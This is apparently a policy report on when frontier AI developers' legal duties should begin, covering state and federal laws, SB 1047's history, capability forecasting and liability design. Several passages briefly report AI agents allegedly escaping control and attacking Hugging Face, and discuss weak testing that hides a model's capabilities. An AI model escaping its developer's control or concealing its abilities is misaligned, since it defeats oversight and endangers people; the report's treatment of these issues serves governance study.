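The secret threshold also makes forecasting harder, because a developer can't calculate its chance of crossing a threshold it doesn't know. The order does let agencies share their assessments with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

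The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August without describing the contents. Outsiders therefore can't tell how early in development the government expects to see a model.

### Proposals for a federal law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, would replace differing state rules with what Rep. Jay Obernolte's office calls a uniform national standard in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two committees on 23 July and had gone no further by early September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce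 it again.

The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but defines large developers differently from the states. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a large developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. This definition would cover some well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses.

The FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would require every frontier developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a model. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Very large developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. These verifiers would assess developers on a continuing basis, so they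 might examine a company's safeguards during a training run.

Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, adds that the department would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, which must cover weight security. If it used this power to require a certain level of security at the start of training, developers could no longer choose when to reach that level. The bill would allow such a rule but doesn't appear to require it.

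Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying a Reuters report). By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

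The draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This could matter more for when legal duties begin than the power to block a release, because some design decisions, such as what to filter from the training data, come before training. A company can judge those decisions only by predicting what the model would otherwise learn. How early the duty applies will depend on the final wording.

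Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, according to a Politico report summarised in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (20 October 2026). Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. A federal judge could then order the company to stop releasing or using the model, if the department requested it.

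The judge could act only on a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Although a "foreseeable" risk can be a predicted one, it must also be "imminent," so a forecast that a model will become dangerous three months into training would probably not qualify.

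### The first duty under each instrument

| Instrument | Trigger | Moment of first duty | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Planned compute | Before training | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Start of a run planned to exceed 10^26 operations | Start of a newcomer's first run; continuous for established developers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Before developing a model, but only company details | Takes effect in January 2027 |
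| Illinois law | Training a model above 10^26 operations | Before developing a model, but only company details | First duties in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 |
| 2026 executive order | Measured cyber ability | None; voluntary access before the first outside release | In effect, with an unpublished framework |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Report by release; framework for large developers | In House committees in September 2026 |
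| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Possibly at the design stage | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Assessment by a registered evaluator | At periodic assessments | Presented to lawmakers by October 2026 |

None of these instruments explicitly makes a duty depend on a capability forecast.

### Whether duties should wait for release

Secrecy is one reason to wait. A report on a planned run can reveal a company's chips, schedule and methods, and a government office that collects such reports becomes a target for spies. Even the voluntary 2026 order calls for protections against leaks, hacking and insiders when the government receives a model.

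Waiting until release also gives regulators better evidence, because they can test the model itself and its safeguards. Before training they have only a forecast of its capabilities, which can be far too low, as it was for Cybench. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws.

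These are good reasons not to stop a training run or demand the most expensive security because of a single forecast, but weaker reasons to have no early duties at all. A confidential notice with a start date and a compute estimate would reveal little, and the states already have confidential channels for internal-use summaries.

Release-stage rules also come too late for theft and internal use, which can happen months before a transparency report is due. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing. The states' frameworks and quarterly summaries address internal use, but they depend on the developer's own standards and assessments.

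None of the three state laws now requires reports of stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, although New York's 2025 version would have. This gap is the hardest to defend, because a theft report can remain confidential and requires no forecast, since the theft has already happened.

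## Ways to write a predicted capability into a legal duty

A law could tie duties to a capability forecast in several ways, or it could avoid forecasts by tying duties to the developer's size. A hypothetical training run shows how the results differ.

Suppose a developer plans a four-month run of 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 January. It already has basic security, which stops ordinary criminals. If the model crosses a threshold for help with cyberattacks, the law requires strong security, which costs $100 million and takes nine months to build. The developer must therefore decide by 1 April of the previous year whether to build it. On that date, it predicts that the model will score just over one standard error below the threshold, which means a 15 per cent chance of crossing it.

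| Design | Must strong security be ready on 1 January? |
|---|---|
| The developer declares an expected level and meets that level's duties | No, if it declares the most likely level |
| Duties apply unless the developer shows that the model won't cross | Yes, unless the law accepts a 15 per cent risk as proof |
| Duties apply above a stated probability | Yes if the figure is 10 per cent, no if it is 20 |
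| The regulator makes the prediction | Only if the regulator's own estimate is high enough |
| All developers above a certain size meet basic duties | No |

In 100 runs like this one, about 15 models would cross the threshold. A law that required strong security only when a crossing was more likely than not would leave all 15 without it. Requiring it for every run would protect all 15 at a cost of $10 billion, or about $670 million per model that crossed. The real cost would be lower, because developers can reuse much of the security for later models.

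### A declared level

A declaration is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to compare the developer's security with the level it declared. But an honest developer can declare the most likely level, which in the example is below the threshold, and not build strong security. The law could instead require developers to declare a level that the model has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. The developer in the example would then have to declare the higher level and build strong security.

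A regulator could check a declaration more easily if it knew more about the run. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, builds on commitments that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Belfield suggests that before a large run, companies share the following with the public or with governments:

- the planned dates, expected compute and a description of the training data;
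- the expected capability level, and whether it approaches a risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor the model's abilities during training;
- the location and owner of the computing cluster, and its security measures;
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have.

Under scaling laws, the dates, compute, data and expected capability should fit together. If they don't, the regulator has a reason to ask questions.

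Companies may object that these details reveal their costs and release dates to competitors. Belfield would let them give sensitive details only to governments. For example, a company might state publicly that its security is adequate and tell only the government which RAND level it has reached. This would take little extra work because companies already have the information.

A harder problem is that the cross-check can miss gains from post-training like those of OpenAI's o1, so a declaration that was far too low could still match the other figures. Sharing a forecast also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Similarly, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must forecast their next risk tier but largely decide for themselves when to start preparing.

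### SB 1047's exemption for models predicted to be safe

A law can instead put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring strong security unless the developer shows that the model will stay below the threshold. Whether the developer is exempt then depends on the standard of proof. If the model has a 15 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, the developer is exempt if it must show only that crossing is unlikely, but not if it must rule that out.

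California's SB 1047 was the fullest attempt at such a rule. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing a margin for safety and for changes after training. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer whose model had a 15 per cent chance of developing such a capability could hardly have met this standard.

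A developer could make the determination more easily if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had one. The forum post *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that only the few companies training the most powerful models would have needed to justify the determination without such a comparison. This was a sensible use of forecasting, because predicting that one model will be weaker than another is easier than predicting its exact score. However, the post warns that benchmarks are noisy, so a literal reading of "all" could disqualify a clearly weaker model.

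A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Before training, it needed protections against theft, the ability to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. These duties were based on a prediction of the model's capabilities, and they ended if tests after training showed that the model was safe.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended by April, called the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made seeking one optional.

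### Good-faith errors

The first version had no specific protection for honest mistakes. Legislators soon added one, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the version of 20 March 2024. A developer that had wrongly cleared its model in good faith still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had avoided.

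The protection did not cover careless forecasts. Under the April text, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of certain expert bodies, had identified it by the time the model was released. A court could therefore judge a developer by knowledge that nobody had when training began, unless the developer had reported a good-faith error in time.

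Suppose the developer in the example had received an exemption and its model crossed the threshold on 1 March. Training ends on 30 April, and the developer reports the error on 30 May and starts building strong security. It has obeyed the law throughout, but the model's weights lack that security for about a year after the model crossed the threshold. Stopping the model's operation doesn't protect the weights from theft.

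### Why legislators dropped the exemption

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption, partly because developers had to assess a model before it existed. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to train the model to test it but couldn't train it until it had made that assessment. The Chamber overstated the problem, since developers without an exemption could train once they had the required safeguards.

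The committee's more basic reason was that the bill treated every model above a certain amount of compute as risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. *Thoughts on SB 1047* predicted instead that the next generation of models above the threshold would be harmless in most cases, and argued that the change would raise costs without improving safety. That argument holds only if developers rarely exempt a dangerous model by mistake. If they exempted every model with a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, about one exemption in seven would be wrong.

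The bill still set standards that the state could enforce before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) objected in a July letter that safety practices were too new for such standards, and that the state might require the wrong practices. It added that a developer couldn't specify every test before a run lasting several months. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Under that approach, the developer in the example would decide for itself whether a 15 per cent risk justified strong security.

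Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted some of these points in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that developers would have to record their specific tests before deployment instead of before training. They would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.

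### Security before training, and the veto

The California Legislature passed the final text in late August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The training run in the example would qualify because it would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Before training began, the developer had to have reasonable protections against theft, a way to promptly shut down the training and every copy it controlled, and a written safety and security protocol. California, New York and Illinois each later passed a law, but none of the three requires security before training in this way.

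The final text no longer mentioned a forecast, but developers would still have needed one. Their protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including the risk from sophisticated attackers, and before training they could only have predicted those risks. The bill left the courts to decide how much risk was acceptable. The state could have argued that a 15 per cent chance of crossing the threshold made strong security appropriate, and the developer could have disagreed. The court would have considered how well the developer had investigated the risks and how its protocol compared with those of similar companies.

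Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

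His point about smaller models applies more strongly to the final bill than to the early versions, which also covered some models that developers could expect to perform as well as larger ones. Legislators had removed that provision, which would have brought some capable smaller models under the law. They had also removed the exemption, which would have released harmless large models.

The blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* argues that restrictions on use can't replace rules for safe development, because nobody can enforce those restrictions on users or on the AI systems themselves. This argument is especially convincing when a model is stolen, since a thief will ignore any restrictions on use.

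### A stated probability

Instead of leaving the acceptable risk to a court, a law could state it as a number. One way to choose the number is a cost-benefit rule that American lawyers call the Hand formula, after a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand:

act if probability × harm > cost of the safeguard.

The harm should include only what the safeguard would prevent. Suppose that strong security cuts the chance of theft from 10 to 2 per cent, a reduction of 8 percentage points, and that the theft of a model above the threshold would cause $10 billion of damage. For the run in the example, the expected benefit is

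0.15 × 0.08 × $10 billion = $120 million.

This is more than the $100 million cost, so the developer should build strong security. The same figures give the lowest chance of crossing at which the security is worth its cost:

| Damage from a theft | Chance of crossing needed to justify strong security |
|---|---|
| $500 million | None is high enough |
| $5 billion | 25% |
| $10 billion | 12.5% |
| $100 billion | 1.25% |

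Every input is open to dispute. The damage estimate matters most, because plausible values can differ a hundredfold and there are few past cases to learn from. Doubling the forecast's standard error would raise the chance of crossing the capability threshold from 15 to 30 per cent. The reduction in theft depends on what attackers will try, and the cost depends on how many later models will use the same security. If the estimates of the damage, the chance of crossing and the reduction in theft were each too low by a factor of three, the expected benefit would be too low by a factor of 27.

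A company and the public can also reach different answers from the same forecast, because the company pays for the security but bears only part of the harm. A legislature could avoid repeated arguments by doing the calculation once and writing the resulting probability into law. The developer would then need only to forecast its chance of crossing the capability threshold. However, if the legal limit were 20 per cent and the forecast came out at 21, the developer would have good reason to look for a method that gave 19.

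A limit for each run also does not account for the number of runs. Under a 20 per cent limit, five developers that each had an independent 15 per cent chance of crossing the capability threshold would not need strong security, but the chance that at least one of them crossed it would be about 56 per cent.

### The regulator's forecast

A regulator that makes the forecasts itself has less reason than a developer to underestimate a model's capabilities, and it can use the same thresholds and methods for every company. But it usually knows less than the developer about the training data and post-training plans. If it estimates a 30 per cent chance for the run in the example and the developer estimates 15 per cent, the law must settle which estimate applies. A six-month appeal would use up most of the time needed to build the security. Anthropic also pointed out in its letter on SB 1047 that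 the state agencies lacked first-hand experience of developing frontier models.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the company continued as planned. If the estimate passed a set level, the company would have to pause development until people had audited its safety and the estimated risk of resuming had fallen. To protect trade secrets, the models would run in secure environments and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

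Abaluck bases the trigger for a pause on the chance of a disaster, which is much lower than the chance that a model crosses a capability threshold. In the example, with basic security and a 10 per cent chance of theft, the chance that someone steals a model above the threshold is 1.5 per cent, and not every theft would lead to a disaster. The trigger would therefore have to be set very low. Abaluck considers a 10 per cent risk of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable, but leaves the exact level open because even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown.

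The main difficulty is checking whether the forecasts are accurate, since the disasters are rare or have never happened. Abaluck would test the forecasting models on more frequent events, such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models. In June 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. For now, Abaluck would use superforecasters' predictions as well. But even superforecasters have predicted progress on a dangerous ability far later than it came, as they did with the virology test. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores also would not prove that a model could forecast a biological attack.

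### Basic duties for every large developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base regulation on the company instead of the model. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year. A company can predict its own budget much more easily than its next model's skill at cyberattacks. The rule would still apply if a new training method produced a powerful model with little compute.

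Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a serious problem with triggers based on capability. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. A trigger based on forecasts would create the same incentive, since a developer could avoid the proxy runs that might predict a model will cross the capability threshold. Under a spending trigger, a company above the limit is regulated whether or not it looks for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks don't come from any one model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security.

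Company-level rules that apply only above a spending limit would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, for example by distilling a larger company's model. Lowering the limit would catch more of these companies but also burden many harmless ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose company-level rules as the only form of regulation, so a law could still cover dangerous models from small companies separately.

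A company's size also doesn't determine how much security its next model needs. Under basic duties alone, the developer in the example would start the run protected against criminals but not against stronger attackers. A legislature could require strong security from every large company, but the $100 million in the example is 10% of the annual budget of a company that spends $1 billion and 0.5% for one that spends $20 billion. The law could therefore require strong security from the very largest companies whatever they predict. Other companies above the $1 billion limit would keep basic security and forecast the model's capabilities before each large run. They would need strong security only if the chance of crossing the capability threshold exceeded a stated figure.

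## Holding a developer to account for its forecast

If a developer's own forecast determines whether it must have strong security, a low forecast can save it $100 million. A law that relies on forecasts must therefore specify what the developer is accountable for. Legislators could penalise a developer for making no forecast, for stating one it doesn't believe, for using a poor method or for being wrong.

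| Duty | Evidence of a breach | Behaviour the duty encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Make a forecast | No dated forecast on file | Filing something, however vague |
| State it honestly | Internal estimates or messages that contradict it | Candour, or keeping doubts out of writing |
| Use a reasonable method | Missing test runs or assumptions with no support | Careful work, or copying whatever method a court last accepted |
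| Be right | Test results that contradict it | Accuracy, or weak tests that find nothing |

A duty to make a forecast is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to check that the document exists, but it achieves little unless the law also specifies the contents. An inspector can check a prediction that a model, with stated post-training and tools, has a 10 per cent chance of scoring above 60 on a named test by 1 May, but nobody can check a prediction that it is "unlikely to pose a serious cyber risk".

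### Incentives to misforecast

Suppose the law requires strong security when the chance of crossing the capability threshold is above 10 per cent. The developer in the previous section's example, whose honest estimate is 15 per cent, can avoid this requirement by reporting 9 per cent. It may not even have to lie, because an estimate depends on many small choices, such as which proxy runs to include and how much to add for post-training, and the developer can make each choice in its own favour.

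Investors create the opposite incentive, because they pay more for a company whose next model sounds impressive. National Law Review describes a wave of lawsuits and investigations over "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI. Federal prosecutors in New York have indicted two executives over allegedly false statements about their companies' AI. A developer could tell investors that its next model will outperform expert programmers and tell a regulator that the same model will be little use to hackers. Much of hacking is programming, so a regulator that sees both statements can ask the developer to reconcile them.

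A developer can also protect a low forecast by testing weakly. If a model could score 65 but the evaluators limit its tokens and record 52, a forecast of 50 looks very accurate and nobody notices that the model has crossed a threshold of 60. Weak testing can also happen by accident, as when Anthropic omitted basic techniques from some of its tests. Whoever judges the forecast therefore needs test results that the developer doesn't control, or at least the right to repeat the tests.

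### SB 53's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 already prohibits a frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. The law makes an exception for good-faith statements, but only if they were also reasonable at the time, so a sincere forecast based on careless work isn't protected.

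The rule probably covers a forecast that a planned model won't give expert help with biological weapons, because that is a claim about catastrophic risk. It may not cover a predicted benchmark score unless the developer uses the score to argue that the model is safe. The law's definition covers only a model that "was trained", so a developer might also argue that the rule doesn't apply to claims about a model that doesn't exist yet.

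The penalties are small. According to the California State Assembly, legislators added the good-faith exception by amendment and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Under the statute text reproduced by AGORA, that maximum applies to each violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk. A single $1 million fine would not deter a developer that saved $100 million with a dishonest forecast.

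Violations are also hard to prove. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers matter most when a forecast is dishonest, because the best evidence is what the forecasters told each other. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the authorities. It also requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years. A law on forecasts could extend this requirement to internal estimates and drafts.

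A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how vague wording can make such a rule hard to enforce. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. It replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. It also called its framework's wording ambiguous, though Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the wording clear. A court would have to settle what the framework required before it could decide whether OpenAI had complied.

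California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even an Attorney General with subpoena power can struggle to find out what a developer knew.

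### Predictions in securities law

American securities law has dealt with honest but mistaken predictions for decades. Public companies often predict their revenue or describe plans for new products, and shareholders sue when the predictions fail. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a company can't be liable. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company is protected in a private lawsuit if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the result differ. It is also protected unless the plaintiff proves that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading, so proving carelessness isn't enough.

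The protection also covers the stated assumptions behind a prediction. It doesn't cover initial public offerings or lawsuits by the government, and a company can lose it for three years after certain convictions or orders for securities fraud. The section does not require a company to update an outdated prediction.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company can knowingly make a false prediction and escape liability by adding good warnings. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* argues that it can, because giving good warnings is a separate defence from not knowing the prediction was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, has urged courts to consider what the company knew about past facts.

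An AI law should not copy the defence based on warnings. An investor who reads a warning can offer less for the shares or refuse to buy them, but a hospital attacked with a stolen model has no such choice. Any developer could also try to use the defence by adding a sentence saying that capabilities are hard to predict. The law should also include a duty to update forecasts, since a checkpoint test may show within weeks that a forecast was too low.

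The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) offers a better model. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, stated when it sold shares that it believed it was obeying the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion.

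Akin Gump's *High Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements* gives the Court's example of a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful". That statement implies that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry, such as consulting a lawyer. If it made none and didn't say so, investors may have a claim. Similarly, a developer that reports a 10 per cent chance of crossing a threshold implies that it did some real forecasting. The report would be misleading if the developer had run no small models, or if it had run eight and based the figure on the three weakest.

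The Court also set limits that would protect honest forecasters. A company doesn't have to mention every fact that points the other way, because people expect an opinion to weigh conflicting evidence. Leaving out one proxy run with an unusually high result would therefore not make a forecast misleading. A plaintiff must also identify particular missing facts, and can't just complain that the company didn't explain itself. This second limit is too generous for a regulator, which can require the developer to explain itself from the start and then doesn't have to guess what is missing.

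### Declared and defended assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that any claim of safety based on tests depends on assumptions that developers seldom state. They propose requiring developers to publish these assumptions with a justification for each, leaving out details that could help an attacker. Independent experts would review the justifications, and development would have to stop if they were inadequate.

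Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind predictions about future models. The table below merges two of them and adds the evidence a regulator might request for a capability forecast.

| Assumption | Evidence the developer could supply |
|---|---|
| The forecast covers every relevant way to cause harm | A list of attack methods, reviewed by outside specialists |
| A model that fails the test lacks the dangerous ability | Reasons why an attacker couldn't get around the missing skill |
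| Evaluators drew out the full ability of the models they tested | Results after fine-tuning, with good tools and a high token limit |
| Warning signs will appear early enough | The planned test dates and the calculation of the safety buffer |
| The forecast includes everything that will change | Planned compute, data, algorithms and post-training |
| The method is accurate | Errors from past forecasts, including the failures |

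Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions. They are more hopeful about justifying assumptions about misuse by people, where experts can anticipate what an attacker would try, than about AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods no human considered. They consider it feasible to track what goes into a model if developers report it honestly, but they see no way to predict how much compute separates a warning sign from the dangerous ability. They add that forecasters had no track record in 2024 and might not get many generations of models in which to build one.

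Taken literally, their rule would stop most leading developers today. That position is coherent for people who consider the risk extreme, but a legislature that wants training to continue needs a milder consequence, such as treating an unsupported assumption as extra uncertainty. In the earlier example, a forecast of 50 with a standard error of 8 points gave an 11 per cent chance of crossing a threshold of 60. If the developer can't justify its assumption about post-training, the regulator could double the standard error to 16, which would raise the chance to 27 per cent. A developer facing a limit of 20 per cent would then have to build strong security or find better evidence.

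Such an adjustment would be partly arbitrary in size, and it can't correct every fault. If the developer has overlooked an entire method of attack, its test measures the wrong ability. A wider margin around the score doesn't fix that, so the regulator should reject the forecast.

Courts would also need a standard for what counts as a reasonable forecasting method. Common practice is a weak standard in a new field, because every company might make the same mistake, such as ignoring gains from post-training. Judges have some experience with technical predictions, for example from disputes over power plants' projected emissions. A regulator can make the judges' task easier by requiring developers to register their method and planned proxy runs before seeing the results. A developer that leaves out a run, or changes its method after an alarming result, would then have to explain why.

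### Scoring forecasts

Judging whether a forecast was right seems simpler, since it needs no inquiry into motives or methods. The usual measure for predictions of yes-or-no events is the Brier score:

score = (f − o)².

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated chance of crossing | Score if the model crosses | Score if it doesn't |
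|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

On average, forecasters get the best score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p.

The reward for honesty is tiny, however, when the lie is small. The developer that believes 15 per cent and reports 9 worsens its expected score by only 0.06², or 0.0036. If the regulator charged a fine in proportion to the score, it would have to charge about $28 billion per point to cancel out the $100 million saving. At that rate an honest developer would expect to pay

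0.15 × 0.85 × $28 billion ≈ $3.6 billion,

simply because it couldn't be sure what its model would do.

A few results also reveal very little. Suppose that a developer trains four models, honestly gives each a 10 per cent chance of crossing and is correct about those chances. If the models are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent.

A second developer might also report 10 per cent each time, although the true chance is 30 per cent. The honest developer has a 29 per cent chance of exactly one crossing in four, and the second has a 41 per cent chance, so that result barely helps to tell them apart. The second developer also has a 24 per cent chance of no crossings at all, which would make its record look perfect.

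A longer record would help a regulator tell the honest developer from the other. With 40 independent forecasts, it could investigate any developer with eight or more crossings. It would wrongly investigate the honest developer about 4 per cent of the time and miss the other about 6 per cent of the time. But the regulator will need an answer before any company has trained 40 leading models. It could collect more results by scoring predictions for many benchmarks and checkpoints, but these aren't independent, since one improvement in post-training can raise many scores together.

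A single crossing counts heavily against a forecast that called it extremely unlikely. If a developer reports a chance of one in 1,000 and the model crosses the threshold, a faulty forecast is a much more likely explanation than bad luck. All these comparisons assume that someone detects the crossing. If weak tests fail to detect it, a forecast of 10 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.81, where lower is better. Developers with the weakest tests can therefore appear to be the most accurate forecasters.

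### Strict liability, safe harbours and candour

Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. If the law fined every developer whose model crossed a threshold that the developer had forecast it would not cross, courts would never have to examine forecasting methods. But an honest developer with four models would have a 34 per cent chance of a fine. It could protect itself by forecasting greater capabilities than it expected, which would at least lead it to build more security, or by making sure that its tests never found a crossing.

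Strict liability for harm gives a developer less reason to distort its forecast. If it must pay for the damage from a stolen model whatever it predicted, it benefits from an accurate private estimate. This incentive fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. In the previous section's example, a theft would cause $10 billion of damage, and strong security costing $100 million prevented an expected $120 million of damage. A company with only $5 billion to lose would save an expected $60 million, so it would not build the security. Victims might also be unable to prove which company's model the attackers used.

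A safe harbour for documented methods would excuse an honest developer from penalties for a wrong forecast. SB 1047 would have done something similar for good-faith errors that developers reported in time. To qualify, a developer might have to:

- file the forecast and its assumptions before training;
- disclose every proxy run and every forecasting method it tried;
- update the forecast when new tests contradict it;
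- let outsiders repeat the tests.

Developers may settle on whichever accepted method gives the lowest figures and stop looking for a better one. Requiring them to report results from every method they tried reduces this risk, though they could still avoid trying a method that they expect to give high figures.

Harsh liability could also make forecasts less candid. Where forecasting is voluntary, developers are safest saying nothing, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements may encourage silence despite its good-faith exception. Where forecasting is compulsory, employees may stop writing down their doubts, and lawyers may replace numbers with general warnings. Protection from lawsuits doesn't solve this by itself. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* explains that Congress hoped the 1995 safe harbour would encourage companies to share predictions. The SEC later observed that companies had not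 responded with more or better predictions, partly because courts had given little guidance on how the safe harbour worked.

Experience with securities law suggests pairing legal protection with a duty to forecast. Confidential filing would also help, because the developer could report a high chance of a dangerous ability without alarming customers or alerting thieves. The heaviest penalties should fall on hidden runs and on internal estimates that contradict the forecast, since a regulator can prove either from a single case. Poor accuracy takes many cases to prove and should draw a gentler response. If a developer's past forecasts were on average 5 points too low, for instance, the regulator could require it to add 5 points to the next one.

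## When a model proves more capable than forecast

A developer that has underestimated its model has to deal with the model before anyone debates the forecast. The developer in the earlier example started a four-month training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 January. It had estimated a 15 per cent chance that the model would cross the cyberattack threshold and had built only basic security. On 15 March, a checkpoint scored well above the forecast in a quick test.

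When a model scores higher than forecast, someone has to judge whether the score is real. Legal deadlines may start. The developer limits training and internal use, secures the weights, repeats the tests and tells the regulator. It then resumes work or abandons the model.

### How much evidence counts as knowing

Suppose the quick test flags 90 per cent of the models that have crossed and 20 per cent of those that haven't. In 1,000 runs like this one, 150 models cross and the test flags 135 of them, but it also flags 170 of the other 850. The chance that a flagged model has crossed is therefore

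135 / (135 + 170) ≈ 44 per cent.

The developer can truthfully say that it doesn't know its model is dangerous, although the chance has almost tripled since the forecast.

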